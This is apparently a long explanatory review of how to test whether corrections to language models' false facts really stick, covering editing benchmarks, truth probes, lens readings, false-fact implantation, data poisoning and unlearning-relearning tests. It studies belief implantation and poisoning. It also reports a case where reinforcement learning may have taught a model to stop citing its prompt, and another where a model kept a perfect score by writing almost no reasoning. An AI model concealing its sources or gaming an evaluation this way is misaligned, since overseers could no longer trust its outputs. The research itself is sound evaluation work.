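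One published example edits a model to name Kisshomaru Ueshiba as the child of the Indian filmmaker Satyajit Ray. The test question then asks for the citizenship of the child of the creator of Feluda, Ray's fictional detective. The benchmark counts "Japan" as correct. The model edited with ROME answered "India". The model edited with KELE answered "Japan" but added a false explanation, that Feluda is Japan's most popular mystery novel. The benchmark's answer is itself debatable, because a son of Satyajit Ray might well be Indian.

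### When the right consequence is undetermined

Hase and colleagues consider it a basic problem for these tests that a new fact may not determine what else should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, Canadian, or from somewhere else. If it learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, the probability it assigns to the species being venomous should change, but even experts may disagree about how much. The example of Anna's family has the same difficulty. If Maria has a son with Anna's father, he is still Anna's half-brother after the correction, so whether the model should stop counting him as her sibling depends on its other information about the family.

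A study can avoid this problem by building an artificial world in which the consequences of an edit can be calculated. Hase and colleagues generated sentences about entities from Wikidata and added dependencies, for example that attending a certain architecture school makes someone likely to be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory, to the same data. If 80% of the school's graduates were architects, changing someone's school to that one should move the probability of "architect" towards 80%, not 100%. After edits, the language model's probabilities for related facts consistently diverged from the Bayesian model's. This method gives an exact standard, but it requires an artificial world and a specially trained model.

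True corrections are easier to judge than invented ones because their consequences can be looked up. For example, anyone can check which territory contains Canberra. Testers can also make judging easier by setting in advance the rule that turns a model's answers into a decision, so that the right decision depends only on the fact.

### Guess the Capital

Tian and Rizoiu use a fixed rule of this kind. For each country they targeted, they trained one copy of a model on 1,000 extra statements of a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and a matched control on 1,000 extra statements of the true one. As a direct test, they compared the probabilities each copy gave the two cities after several sentence openings. They also tested both copies in a game that does not appear in the training text.

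The game has eight city cards. Each card has a pattern of seven yes-or-no answers, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. Each question names the four cards with a "yes" in that place and asks whether the country's capital is one of them. The model answers from memory without seeing the whole board, and a program picks the card whose pattern is closest to the seven answers. Three cards from an invented board for France could have these patterns:

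| Card | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (true) | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin (false) | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Madrid | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 separate Paris from Berlin. The program counts mismatches:

| The model's answers | Paris | Berlin | Madrid | Card picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
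| All fit Paris | 0 | 4 | 4 | Paris |
| As for Paris, except that Q1 fits Berlin | 1 | 3 | 3 | Paris |
| As for Paris, except that Q1 and Q2 fit Berlin | 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| As for Paris, except that Q1, Q2 and Q6 fit Berlin | 3 | 1 | 3 | Berlin |
| As for Paris, except that Q1 and Q2 fit Berlin and Q4 is wrong | 3 | 3 | 1 | Madrid |

The strength of the model's answers settles a tie. One stray answer therefore never changes the decision, and a mix of true and false answers can lead to a third city. If the model picks Madrid, the false fact may be part of the reason, so the separate answers need checking before anyone dismisses the choice as an unrelated error.

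Some models answer "true" to almost anything, as the logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues showed. To cancel that habit, Tian and Rizoiu also ask about the other four cards and compare:

$$p_j = \sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ell(S_j) - \ell(S_j^c)\right]\right)$$

$S_j$ is the group of four cards in question $j$, and $S_j^c$ is the remaining four. $\ell$ is the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false", and $\sigma$ converts half the difference between the two values of $\ell$ into a probability. Suppose a model's $\ell$ is 3 on every question, plus 1 when the model favors the group and minus 1 when it doesn't. The two values are then 4 and 2, and half their difference is 1, so $p_j$ is 0.73. The constant 3 doesn't affect $p_j$ because it cancels in the subtraction.

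Each model went through five training runs. The averages were:

| Model | Direct answers that favored the false capital, after false training | False card picked: true training, false training | True card picked: true training, false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9%, 21.3% | 56.5%, 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6%, 5.6% | 88.7%, 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8%, 4.9% | 91.4%, 87.6% |
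| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4%, 6.8% | 84.7%, 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1%, 2.8% | 95.8%, 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1%, 13.4% | 88.1%, 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3%, 2.7% | 99.4%, 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6%, 6.4% | 84.2%, 78.9% |

Training on the false capital changed 95.8–100% of direct answers to that capital but raised picks of the false card by only 1.7–14.4 percentage points. Most of the models still picked the true card in most games, although someone who asked them only direct questions would conclude that the false fact had replaced the true one.

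The program's tolerance for stray answers is only part of the reason. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the falsely trained Qwen2.5-0.5B took the false side 42% of the time, compared with 27–29% after true training. In the direct test, it gave the false answer 100% of the time. The training text probably matters more, because it consisted of short sentences built from five templates that resemble the direct test but not the game. False facts carried over to downstream tasks much better when Slocum and colleagues trained models on varied documents. The small Qwen models also continued to see 465 true statements about each target country, which helped preserve the true fact. In single runs without those statements, though, false picks still rose only slightly.

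The opposite mismatch also occurred. With 500 false statements per country, two small Qwen models still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so those facts would pass a direct test. Yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which Qwen2.5-0.5B switched from the true card to the false one, and 12 of the 18 such games for the 1.5B model. In the smaller model, these facts would pass only narrowly, because the true capital's lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token, which made it about 1.2 times as probable per token as the false one.

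Training on the false fact also caused more wrong picks than the false card explains. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy fell from 69% to 55% on questions that separated the two capitals but rose slightly on questions that grouped them, so many of the model's "other" errors probably came from the false fact.

A general benchmark would have missed most of this. After training on a false capital for Spain, Qwen3.5-9B lost 4.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A copy trained on the true capital scored only 0.3 points higher, so most of the loss came from the extra training.

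### Correcting the false capitals

Tian and Rizoiu then took models that had been taught false capitals and trained them on the true ones. Few studies train from false to true, which is closer to a real correction, although these models had learned the error only recently and had known the truth before that.

In one study with Qwen2.5-1.5B, false statements had replaced every true statement about the target countries. After correction, the models favored the true capital in 96–100% of direct comparisons, but in the game they picked the true card only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that had never seen the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same correction. Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the factual answer but not the decisions that depend on it.

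Their appendix complicates that conclusion. Before the correction, the falsely trained models still picked the true card in 81–94% of games, so the correction destroyed decisions that false training had mostly left intact. The corrected models picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 games (3%). In 696 games they favored the truth on all five direct questions and still picked a wrong card. They answered the game's questions almost at random, saying "true" on 50.1% of those where it was right and 49.0% of those where it was wrong. They scored 39% even on questions that grouped the true and false capitals together, where believing either should give the same answer. Models given the correction without the earlier false training scored 86% on those questions.

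This result shows that teaching a model a falsehood and then reversing it can damage the model's ability to use the fact. Given the distinction between old consequences and other errors, it is not evidence that the false fact persisted. Training on unrelated statements for the same number of steps did less damage, so the extra training alone does not explain the damage, and the cause is still unknown. The result also comes from only three runs of one small model. Tian and Rizoiu planned to test nine combinations of models and kinds of fact, but six failed a preliminary test, and in two more the control models did not remain reliable.

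A second study gives better evidence that a false association can survive a true correction. In this study, the false statements had been added to the true ones rather than replacing them. Correction brought the models to 98.8% on the direct comparisons, and they still picked the true card in 82.7% of games. But the true capital's typical lead over the false one was about 5 in log-probability, compared with 13–17 in corrected models that had never seen the false capitals. When instructed to use the false capital, the models that had seen it picked it on 125 of 165 boards, while those that hadn't did so on 72. This looks like suppression, since the false capital had almost vanished from direct answers but was still easier to bring out in the models that had seen it. The study had only three runs, and some of its control models had become unreliable in the game.

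Leaving the false statements out of later training did not correct the errors. After 2,048 training steps on text that did not mention the target countries, the number of answers beginning with the false capital had risen from 121 to 146 out of 165.

### The bushfire story

Real misinformation usually contains more than one claim. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported that police in New South Wales had arrested over 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences and charged 24 with lighting fires on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on the posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text, with three runs each. The posts made up less than 2% of the training text.

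They then asked twelve questions about the fires, ten of which didn't mention arson. Models trained on the false posts claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so searching for "183" would have missed more than half of the false claims.

Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately to find out what had taught the models the story. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to arrest claims in 58% of answers when the number was the correct 24 and in 67% when it was 183. Passages about charges led to no arrest claims with either number. The story came from the wording, so correcting the number would not have removed it. The percentages are rough because each version had only 12 answers, but the difference between the two wordings appeared in all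 three runs.

Johnson and Seifert, whom Tian and Rizoiu cite, described a similar pattern in human memory in 1994. Misinformation can keep influencing people's inferences after a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The similarity in behavior does not show that the causes are the same.

Models that saw the false posts also gave the false number less often as training continued, but their answers still led to wrong decisions. Early in training, they answered "183" to 22 of 48 questions about how many people police had charged with lighting fires. By the end they did so 3 times, mostly because they answered "133" instead. Tian and Rizoiu compared each reply with thresholds of 50 and 100, as an official might when deciding whether arson needs a special response. The true figure, 24, is below both thresholds, while 133 and 183 are above both, so changing 183 to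 133 didn't correct either decision. Wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 over the same period.

This fading happened during training on the false posts, not after a correction, so it doesn't show that a corrected error survived. Models that saw only neutral text also drifted towards 133 and ended with 68 wrong decisions, while those trained on the corrected posts ended with 48. None of the models finished with the true figure of 24. Someone checking a correction should therefore look for the right number and the right account of what happened, because both can still be wrong when the old number is gone.

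## Reading the model's internal states after a correction

The tests so far mainly measure what the model outputs after a correction. Someone with the weights can also check whether the model's activations represent "Sydney" or "Canberra" as the true answer. The usual tool is a truth probe, a linear probe trained to separate true statements from false ones.

### Training and checking a truth probe

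Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical design. They take statements whose truth is known, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and run each one through the model. At a chosen layer they record the residual-stream vector $h$ at the last token, which can draw on the whole sentence. They then fit a vector $w$ so that this formula gives high values for true statements and low values for false ones:

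$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector over the training statements, and $w$ is called the truth direction. If $w \cdot (h - \mu)$ equals 2 for a statement, that statement gets a score of 0.88.

A probe trained only on cities may have learned something about cities, so it needs testing on other topics, such as companies or animals. If it works there, testers can apply it to the old and new versions of the corrected fact. They should also include another wrong answer, as in these invented scores:

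| Statement | Before correction | After a complete shift | After a partial shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Melbourne is the capital of Australia | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

"Canberra" scores highest after either correction. But after the partial shift, "Sydney" still scores far above "Melbourne", which suggests that some of the old association remains.

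A high score shows only that the model's activations for a statement resemble those for true statements along one direction. Whether that direction affects the output is a separate matter, which *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) tested in Llama 3 8B. A linear classifier separated true from false statements there with over 95% accuracy in all middle and late layers. The experimenters then shifted every vector in a layer towards the true statements:

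$$h' = h + \alpha(\mu_T - \mu_F)$$

$\mu_T$ and $\mu_F$ are the average vectors for true and false statements, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. The shift tended to make the right answer more probable, even when false sentences came before the question. The truth direction can therefore influence answers, but a probe score for one corrected fact doesn't show that the model used that direction to answer.

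### Probes that respond to wording

A probe can score almost perfectly without detecting truth. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities. From layer 4 on, the probes separated true from false plain statements almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. The probes seemed to detect only whether the city and country matched, regardless of "not".

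The problem went away deeper in the model. At layer 7, a direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, while a general direction that works for both affirmative and negated sentences explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. An early-layer probe could therefore make a correction look successful when it had only linked "Australia" with "Canberra", which is the same fault that the negation tests on edited models looked for.

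The best layer also depends on the task. The truth of arithmetic statements, and of statements that required counting over a list of cities, became readable only in later layers. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the truth direction. Readings from before and after a correction are comparable only if they use the same layer and prompt format. The probe should pass a test on negated statements before the readings are compared.

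### Standard probes on implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues used truth probes on models in which they had implanted false facts. They trained each probe on layer 35 of the altered Llama 3.3 70B model, because a probe trained on the original model might misread activations that training had changed. The training set had 200 statements that correctly or incorrectly categorized a company, plant, artist or other entity. The probes also worked on other collections of simple statements.

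The researchers then took 40 two-choice questions per implanted fact and completed each one twice, once with the true answer and once with the false one. They counted a question as a success for the implanted fact only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. A question would not count if the probe classified both answers as true, as it might when two associations coexist.

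Prompting and SDF both succeeded on most questions, except for egregious facts. Prompting had only suppressed the true facts, as the Kansas example showed, yet the probe classified the prompted falsehoods as true and the facts they displaced as false. A standard truth probe therefore can't distinguish a correction that overwrites an error from one that only suppresses it. It measures what the model treats as true in the current context, which may differ from what its weights still contain.

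Adding a challenge to the prompt made the probe more informative. When the prompt told the model that its training had taught it something false, the probe's readings shifted back towards the truth more for prompted models than for SDF models, which matches how the models behaved under the same challenge.

A weakness of this experiment is that it uses two-choice questions, where the last token may be only the letter of an option. The activations at that token could reflect whether the model would have picked that letter, in which case the probe would again be measuring the expressed answer. Slocum and colleagues also tried answers written as sentences. The probe classified the implanted facts as true less often in that format, but it often classified the false answers as true even in the original model, so it had probably not transferred well.

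### Adversarial probes and leave-one-out training

A standard probe is trained on facts unrelated to the implanted ones, so it can miss a difference that appears only between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues therefore also trained what they call an adversarial probe on the implanted facts themselves. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained the probe to find a single direction at layer 15 that separated truth from falsehood across those 40 facts and 20 others that they had not implanted.

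A probe trained on every fact might learn only that statements about inverse cubes are false. To prevent this, the researchers used leave-one-out training. To test the gravity fact, they trained a probe on the other 59 facts and applied it to statements about gravity, then repeated the process with a different fact left out. A probe can identify the omitted fact as false only if that fact shares some feature with the other falsehoods.

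These probes identified most of the implanted false facts, but they failed on all the events after the model's knowledge cutoff and on three of the five events before it. Only the earlier events had an old answer to replace, so the evidence that SDF can make a replacement look like ordinary knowledge is limited to three facts in one small model. Even for those three, a trace could exist at another layer, in a form that no linear probe can detect, or in a form that the other facts don't share.

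A probe may be able to pick out an implanted fact even if the model believes it. The fact might stand out because the model learned it late, or from generated text with unusual wording. The true implanted facts controlled for this, because a probe that responded only to synthetic training would have classified them as false too. When the researchers left them out of the training set, the probe picked out more of the events before the cutoff, so synthetic training does leave a detectable trace. Two of those events were still often classified as true.

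Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which expresses activations as a combination of many learned features, to break down an adversarial probe's direction and see what the probe was using. Some features were obviously related to falsehood. One responded to conspiracy theories, and another to false claims about geography, including a conversation in which a model insisted that Toronto is the capital of Canada. But the probe also gave lower scores to hypothetical scenarios and higher scores to things that are normal or conventional.

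Slocum and colleagues suspect that the last of these comes from the surprised tone of the synthetic documents. The true implanted facts may not fully control for that tone, because a language model is probably less likely to present a true fact as surprising.

### Repeated falsehoods in continued pretraining

Developers often update a model through continued pretraining, meaning further training on large amounts of ordinary text. If that text repeats a falsehood, the model may come to prefer it. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They paired each of 52 well-known facts with a plausible falsehood, for example that the fastest animal is the tiger rather than the cheetah. They trained the models on texts written as news, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other formats, and varied the share that stated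 the falsehood.

They measured the models' answers, and they also applied the logit lens to every layer to compare the logits of the true and false answers. The last column below gives the average lead of the true answer at the top of the 3B model, which has 36 layers, after all the training:

| Share of texts with the falsehood | False answers, all models | Lead of the true answer, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
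| 10% | 5–9% | About +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | Over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | Over 55% | −7.3 |

The abstract reports a figure of over 55% for doses from 50% up, but only the two highest doses exceeded 55%. At every dose, about a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version, so false answers mostly replaced true ones, and the models did not become much more undecided. The change was often abrupt. At the full dose, it became visible after roughly 1,000 of about 12,000 training steps.

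Churina and colleagues describe the result as overwriting, and some of the internal evidence from a model trained only on falsehoods fits that description. The training texts replaced the zebra with the okapi, and the lens scored "okapi" above "zebra" from as early as layer 9. The cheetah fact looks more like suppression. The lens still scored "cheetah" above "tiger" through layer 24, but the order reversed around layer 28, and by the top layer "tiger" was ahead by 11.5. Churina and colleagues also suggest that training may have damaged the last steps of answering more than the stored knowledge. On average, the shift towards falsehoods was concentrated in layers 25 to 36.

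Lens readings from lower layers deserve less weight. Before the first layer, the lens already favored "cheetah" by about 18, but the vector at the last token contains only that token's own starting values at that point, so the reading can't reflect knowledge about animals. In the middle layers, the average lead was close to zero even early in training, so the lens gave little indication there of either the truth or the falsehood.

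The experimenters also tried to reverse the change by activation patching. They copied the vector at the last token of the prompt from a clean model into the poisoned one, which restored the preference for the truth in up to 56.8% of cases. This worked best in the upper layers, 29 to 36 in the 3B model. But the copied vector contains the results of the clean model's computation, which is nearly complete in those layers. Restoring the preference therefore doesn't show that the poisoned model still held the truth, and it is only weak evidence of where the falsehood is stored.

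Some of the damage in these models may not be caused by falsehoods. The poisoned 3B models lost an average of 0.12 to 0.16 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning scored from 0 to 1. A 3B model trained in the same way on unpoisoned text lost 0.15 to 0.17 by its later checkpoints. Churina and colleagues attribute the decline to poisoning, but their control doesn't support that for this model size.

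This experiment also replaced truths with falsehoods. For real corrections, it mainly shows that the mix of training texts matters. If half the texts still named Sydney, the correction might fail for many prompts even though the model had seen the right answer thousands of times.

### The Jacobian lens and facts in a tag

SDF requires a new training run for each fact or set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. Each training example put a fact in the tag and followed it with a document that assumed the fact was true. They trained the main model, based on Qwen3-8B, on nearly 500,000 such documents about 1,025 facts, along with ordinary conversations to keep its other behavior stable. They then tested it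 on false facts it had never seen.

The main behavioral measure is the belief rate, the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions about unseen facts, the reported rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, a gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in training facts beyond the first 100. An appendix gives lower rates for answers that never cited the prompt, about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000, so the main figures may include some answers that did. In a 27B model, the belief rate reached about 0.9, but the rate for answers without citations never exceeded 0.2, so that model was mostly following the tag openly.

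To check whether the 8B model privately treated the facts as false, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that other researchers introduced in 2026. Before decoding a vector from a middle layer, it estimates what the remaining layers would do to that vector:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

$h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. The matrix $J_\ell$ approximates how much a small change to each number in $h_\ell$ would change each number in the final vector. "Norm" is the model's usual rescaling before the output.

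The falsity readout counts how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens are words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, averaged over layers 16 to 28. At the end of the tag, where the model has just finished reading the fact, the readouts were:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity readout |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on a single fact | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
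| SDF on a single fact | False facts used to train other models | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | Unseen false fact | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

After training, the lens showed almost no sign that the model represented a tagged falsehood as false. Sutradhar and Roger got the same results when they fitted a new lens to each trained model, so it is unlikely that training had simply changed the model's representations too much for a lens fitted to the original model to work. But the model could still represent doubt in a form that doesn't promote any of the listed words.

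Training also lowered the readout for falsehoods in general. For simple false statements placed in the prompt without the tag, it fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. When asked whether invented things such as the mineral "orrenite" were real, the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%, while models trained with SDF on a single fact gave it 34%. If a corrected model seems to accept "Canberra", part of the reason may be that it has become more likely to accept any claim. Testers should therefore take the same readings for false statements unrelated to the correction.

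The results with the tag also show that an old association can remain even when the readout is clean. The lens showed no trace of conflict while a falsehood was in the tag. But when the tag was absent, at the learning rate the researchers chose, the model was no more likely than before to assert the false facts, so the true facts were still in the weights.

Pressure from a user revealed some of what the lens missed. The user asked whether the model was sure, then claimed that authoritative references stated the opposite. A model passed if it kept to the tagged falsehood. On the facts used for the lens readings, the original model passed in 0.6% of conversations and the prompt-conditioned model in 47%. Models trained by SDF on a single fact resisted the pressure better. Within the prompt-conditioned model, the falsity readout did not predict which facts would survive the pressure (a correlation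 of 0.03).

### Training against the test

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely, to stop the model from citing its prompt. A response earned a reward only if it acted on the false fact and never named the tag or prompt as the source, even in its written reasoning. This raised the belief rate, and the model stuck to the false fact in 55% of the conversations with push-back.

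The training reward was almost the same as the belief rate, so the higher rate is hard to interpret. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the facts any more than before. The belief rate was misleading in earlier attempts. At a higher learning rate, the model reached a perfect belief rate by writing almost no reasoning, which left little text in which it could mention the prompt.

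The same danger applies to ordinary corrections. If a developer keeps training until a truth probe favors "Canberra", that probe is no longer an independent test. The developer should set aside some questions and at least one kind of internal reading before training starts, and use them only at the end. The Jacobian lens was not part of the reward, so its readings are more independent than the belief rate, although training could still have changed them indirectly.

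### When behavior and internal readings disagree

If the model answers "Sydney" again under questioning while a probe favors "Canberra", testers should trust the answer over the probe. Once controls have ruled out copying and deference to the user, the return of the old answer shows that the old association survived. The probe reading may be accurate for the prompt on which testers took it but irrelevant to the prompt that brought back the old answer. Logit-lens readings of edited models had a similar limit, since the old answer could rank below the new one at the subject's name and still rank above it at the end of the prompt.

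The opposite case, in which the model always answers "Canberra" but a probe scores "Sydney" higher, is harder to judge. The correction may have only suppressed "Sydney" in a way that no question has yet exposed. In experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, more surviving belief in a displaced fact was associated with more misalignment. The probe may also be faulty. Testers can train a new probe on the corrected model, check it on negated statements and unrelated facts, and see whether "Sydney" scores higher than "Melbourne". If it does, they should treat the correction as doubtful and question the model more thoroughly. They can also shift the activations along the truth direction. If that makes "Sydney" reappear while an equally large shift in a random direction doesn't, the probe's reading is connected to the model's answer.

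If the model does well on every other test, it is less worrying that an adversarial probe can single out "Canberra" from other true statements, because the probe may be detecting a trace left by the training itself. A matched control, a copy of the model trained on documents that name Sydney, can help test this. If the probe singles out "Sydney" just as easily in that copy, it is probably detecting recent training.

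Internal readings can also disagree. In one model, a frozen probe's score rose for whichever answer the model kept, while the model's stated confidence fell. Averaging the readings would hide this disagreement. Each reading should first be tested on facts whose status is already known, for example by checking whether it predicts which answers survive a challenge. Readings that fail should not count as evidence for or against the correction.

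## Testing whether a correction survives further changes to the weights

The tests described so far don't change the corrected model's weights. But developers often fine-tune a model for a new task or edit another fact, and either change could undo the correction. Researchers also retrain models to measure what a model still stores after it has stopped stating a fact.

Most of this research concerns unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge without replacing it. A corrected model should give a new answer instead of none, but the same kind of measurement works in both cases.

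### The logic of a relearning test

Training the corrected model on "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and checking whether it says "Sydney" again does not show whether a link to Sydney survived the correction. The model will say "Sydney", but so would a model that had lost every trace of the error, because the training text supplies the answer.

The speed of relearning is more informative, but only in comparison with a model that never had the link. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with speed tests. Invented facts make a baseline possible because a model can be trained without them. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) took models that had unlearned facts from TOFU, a dataset about fictitious authors, and trained them on those same facts again. Models unlearned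 with the paper's own method relearned the facts more slowly than those unlearned with older methods, but faster than a model retrained without the facts.

Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by splitting the facts targeted for unlearning into two groups, $T$ and $V$. They retrain the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. If nobody could infer the facts in $V$ from those in $T$, any facts in $V$ that the model recovers must still have been in its weights. Retraining on $T$ can bring back $V$ because the unlearning may have made one general change to the model, such as a reluctance to give dates. Undoing that change for some facts then undoes it for the others.

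They also define removal exactly:

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Here $Y$ is the true answer to a question, $\theta$ is the weights after the original training, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the weights after unlearning the date should not be predictably different. By the same standard, a correction has overwritten an error only if nobody could tell from the new weights whether the old answer was "Sydney" or "Melbourne".

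### Dates and invented birthdays

Deeb and Roger ran their main experiments on Llama 3 8B. One dataset contained the years of 20th-century events, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975. They divided it into five groups of 157 facts, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They used plain sentences to make the model unlearn the facts, but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test it.

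They compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference makes the chosen facts less probable while training the model to keep others. RMU disturbs the model's activations on text about the chosen facts. The last method trains the model on sentences that state the wrong options, which makes it the closest to a correction, although it teaches several wrong answers and not one replacement. They measured the result as follows:

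$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts learned in the original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method, provided that unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other knowledge by no more than 5%. Guessing inflates this rate somewhat. If the original model scored 80%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model would have regained about 83% of its advantage over guessing.

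The result was different for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model scored 90%, a rate below 35% would mean a score below 31.5% after retraining. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored about the same, 31.2%, after retraining, so retraining had recovered almost nothing after those two methods.

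Deeb and Roger suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are superficial and easy to reverse, though they tested only one dataset involving such changes. If they are right, experiments that implant an error and then correct it may make errors look easier to remove than they are. The false capitals that Tian and Rizoiu corrected were implanted errors.

To check that the test can find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that was sure to contain them. They taught it birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the upper half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

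The test would probably fail if a model stored each fact in a different place, because restoring one fact would not restore the others. The test can therefore show that a fact was still stored, but not that it was removed.

### When retraining teaches the answers

Recovering answers after further training doesn't show that a model still stored them if the training text helps it work them out. Feng, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) by training Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it could not have been recalling the answers because it was released before TOFU existed. It probably picked up patterns in the questions, and since there were ten questions per author, some may have given hints about others.

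Keeping the test answers out of the retraining text is therefore not enough. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) required that the retraining text give no direct information about the test questions, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also keeps the two sets of text separate. The 2026 paper finds that harmless text can still bring back removed content, and it identifies syntax as the cause. Giving the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts, as in the birthday control, shows how much the retraining text teaches by itself.

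Feng, Xu and colleagues found that relearning tended to take fewer examples when the retraining text had the same format as the text used for unlearning. A test that retrains on only one format may therefore miss facts that retraining on another would bring back.

### Relearning after an edit

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) applied the split to edits, which are closer to corrections. They fine-tuned selected parts of three models, each with seven to nine billion weights, to give the wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half.

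Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the old answers after edits to the parts picked out by causal tracing, the method behind ROME, but only about 20% after edits to the MLP layers where a probe could first read the athlete's sport. There were only three sports, so lucky guesses may account for some of the recovered answers. Probing also showed that the early layers still represented the true sport almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing. Where an edit is made can therefore affect how much of the old answer survives, even though Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where edits succeed.

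In another experiment, Guo and colleagues edited a model to associate every basketball player with golf. They decided against the relearning test for this experiment because a model retrained to associate half the players with basketball could reasonably generalize to the rest.

On CounterFact, retraining recovered nothing, whichever parts of the model the edits had changed. The edits may have overwritten the old answers, or restoring one fact may do little to restore an unrelated one. The second explanation is plausible because a shared mask brought back many old CounterFact answers after ROME and MEMIT edits, though those methods change the weights differently.

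### Removal that resists relearning

Unlearned facts can often still be recovered. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (August 2026) reports recovery well above zero for single facts. In most of the models tested, five unlearning methods did even worse on questions that chain several facts. The paper concludes that these methods mainly suppress the direct route to a fact.

Some newer methods do better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tests one called MCU with Deeb and Roger's procedure. It notes that the accuracy a model regains in retraining is misleading on its own, because a model that starts at 25% and regains 20 points still ends below one that starts at 50% and regains 10. Among versions with nearly the same accuracy before retraining, those with MCU had lower accuracy afterward.

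EMBER, published in June 2026, changes a part of the model that most methods ignore. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, point out that unlearning methods mostly edit MLP layers, although token embeddings also contain knowledge. An embedding is the vector with which a token enters the first layer. EMBER breaks the embeddings down into directions that small groups of tokens share, such as "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand". It picks out the directions tied to the chosen concept and subtracts them:

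$$e_t' = e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

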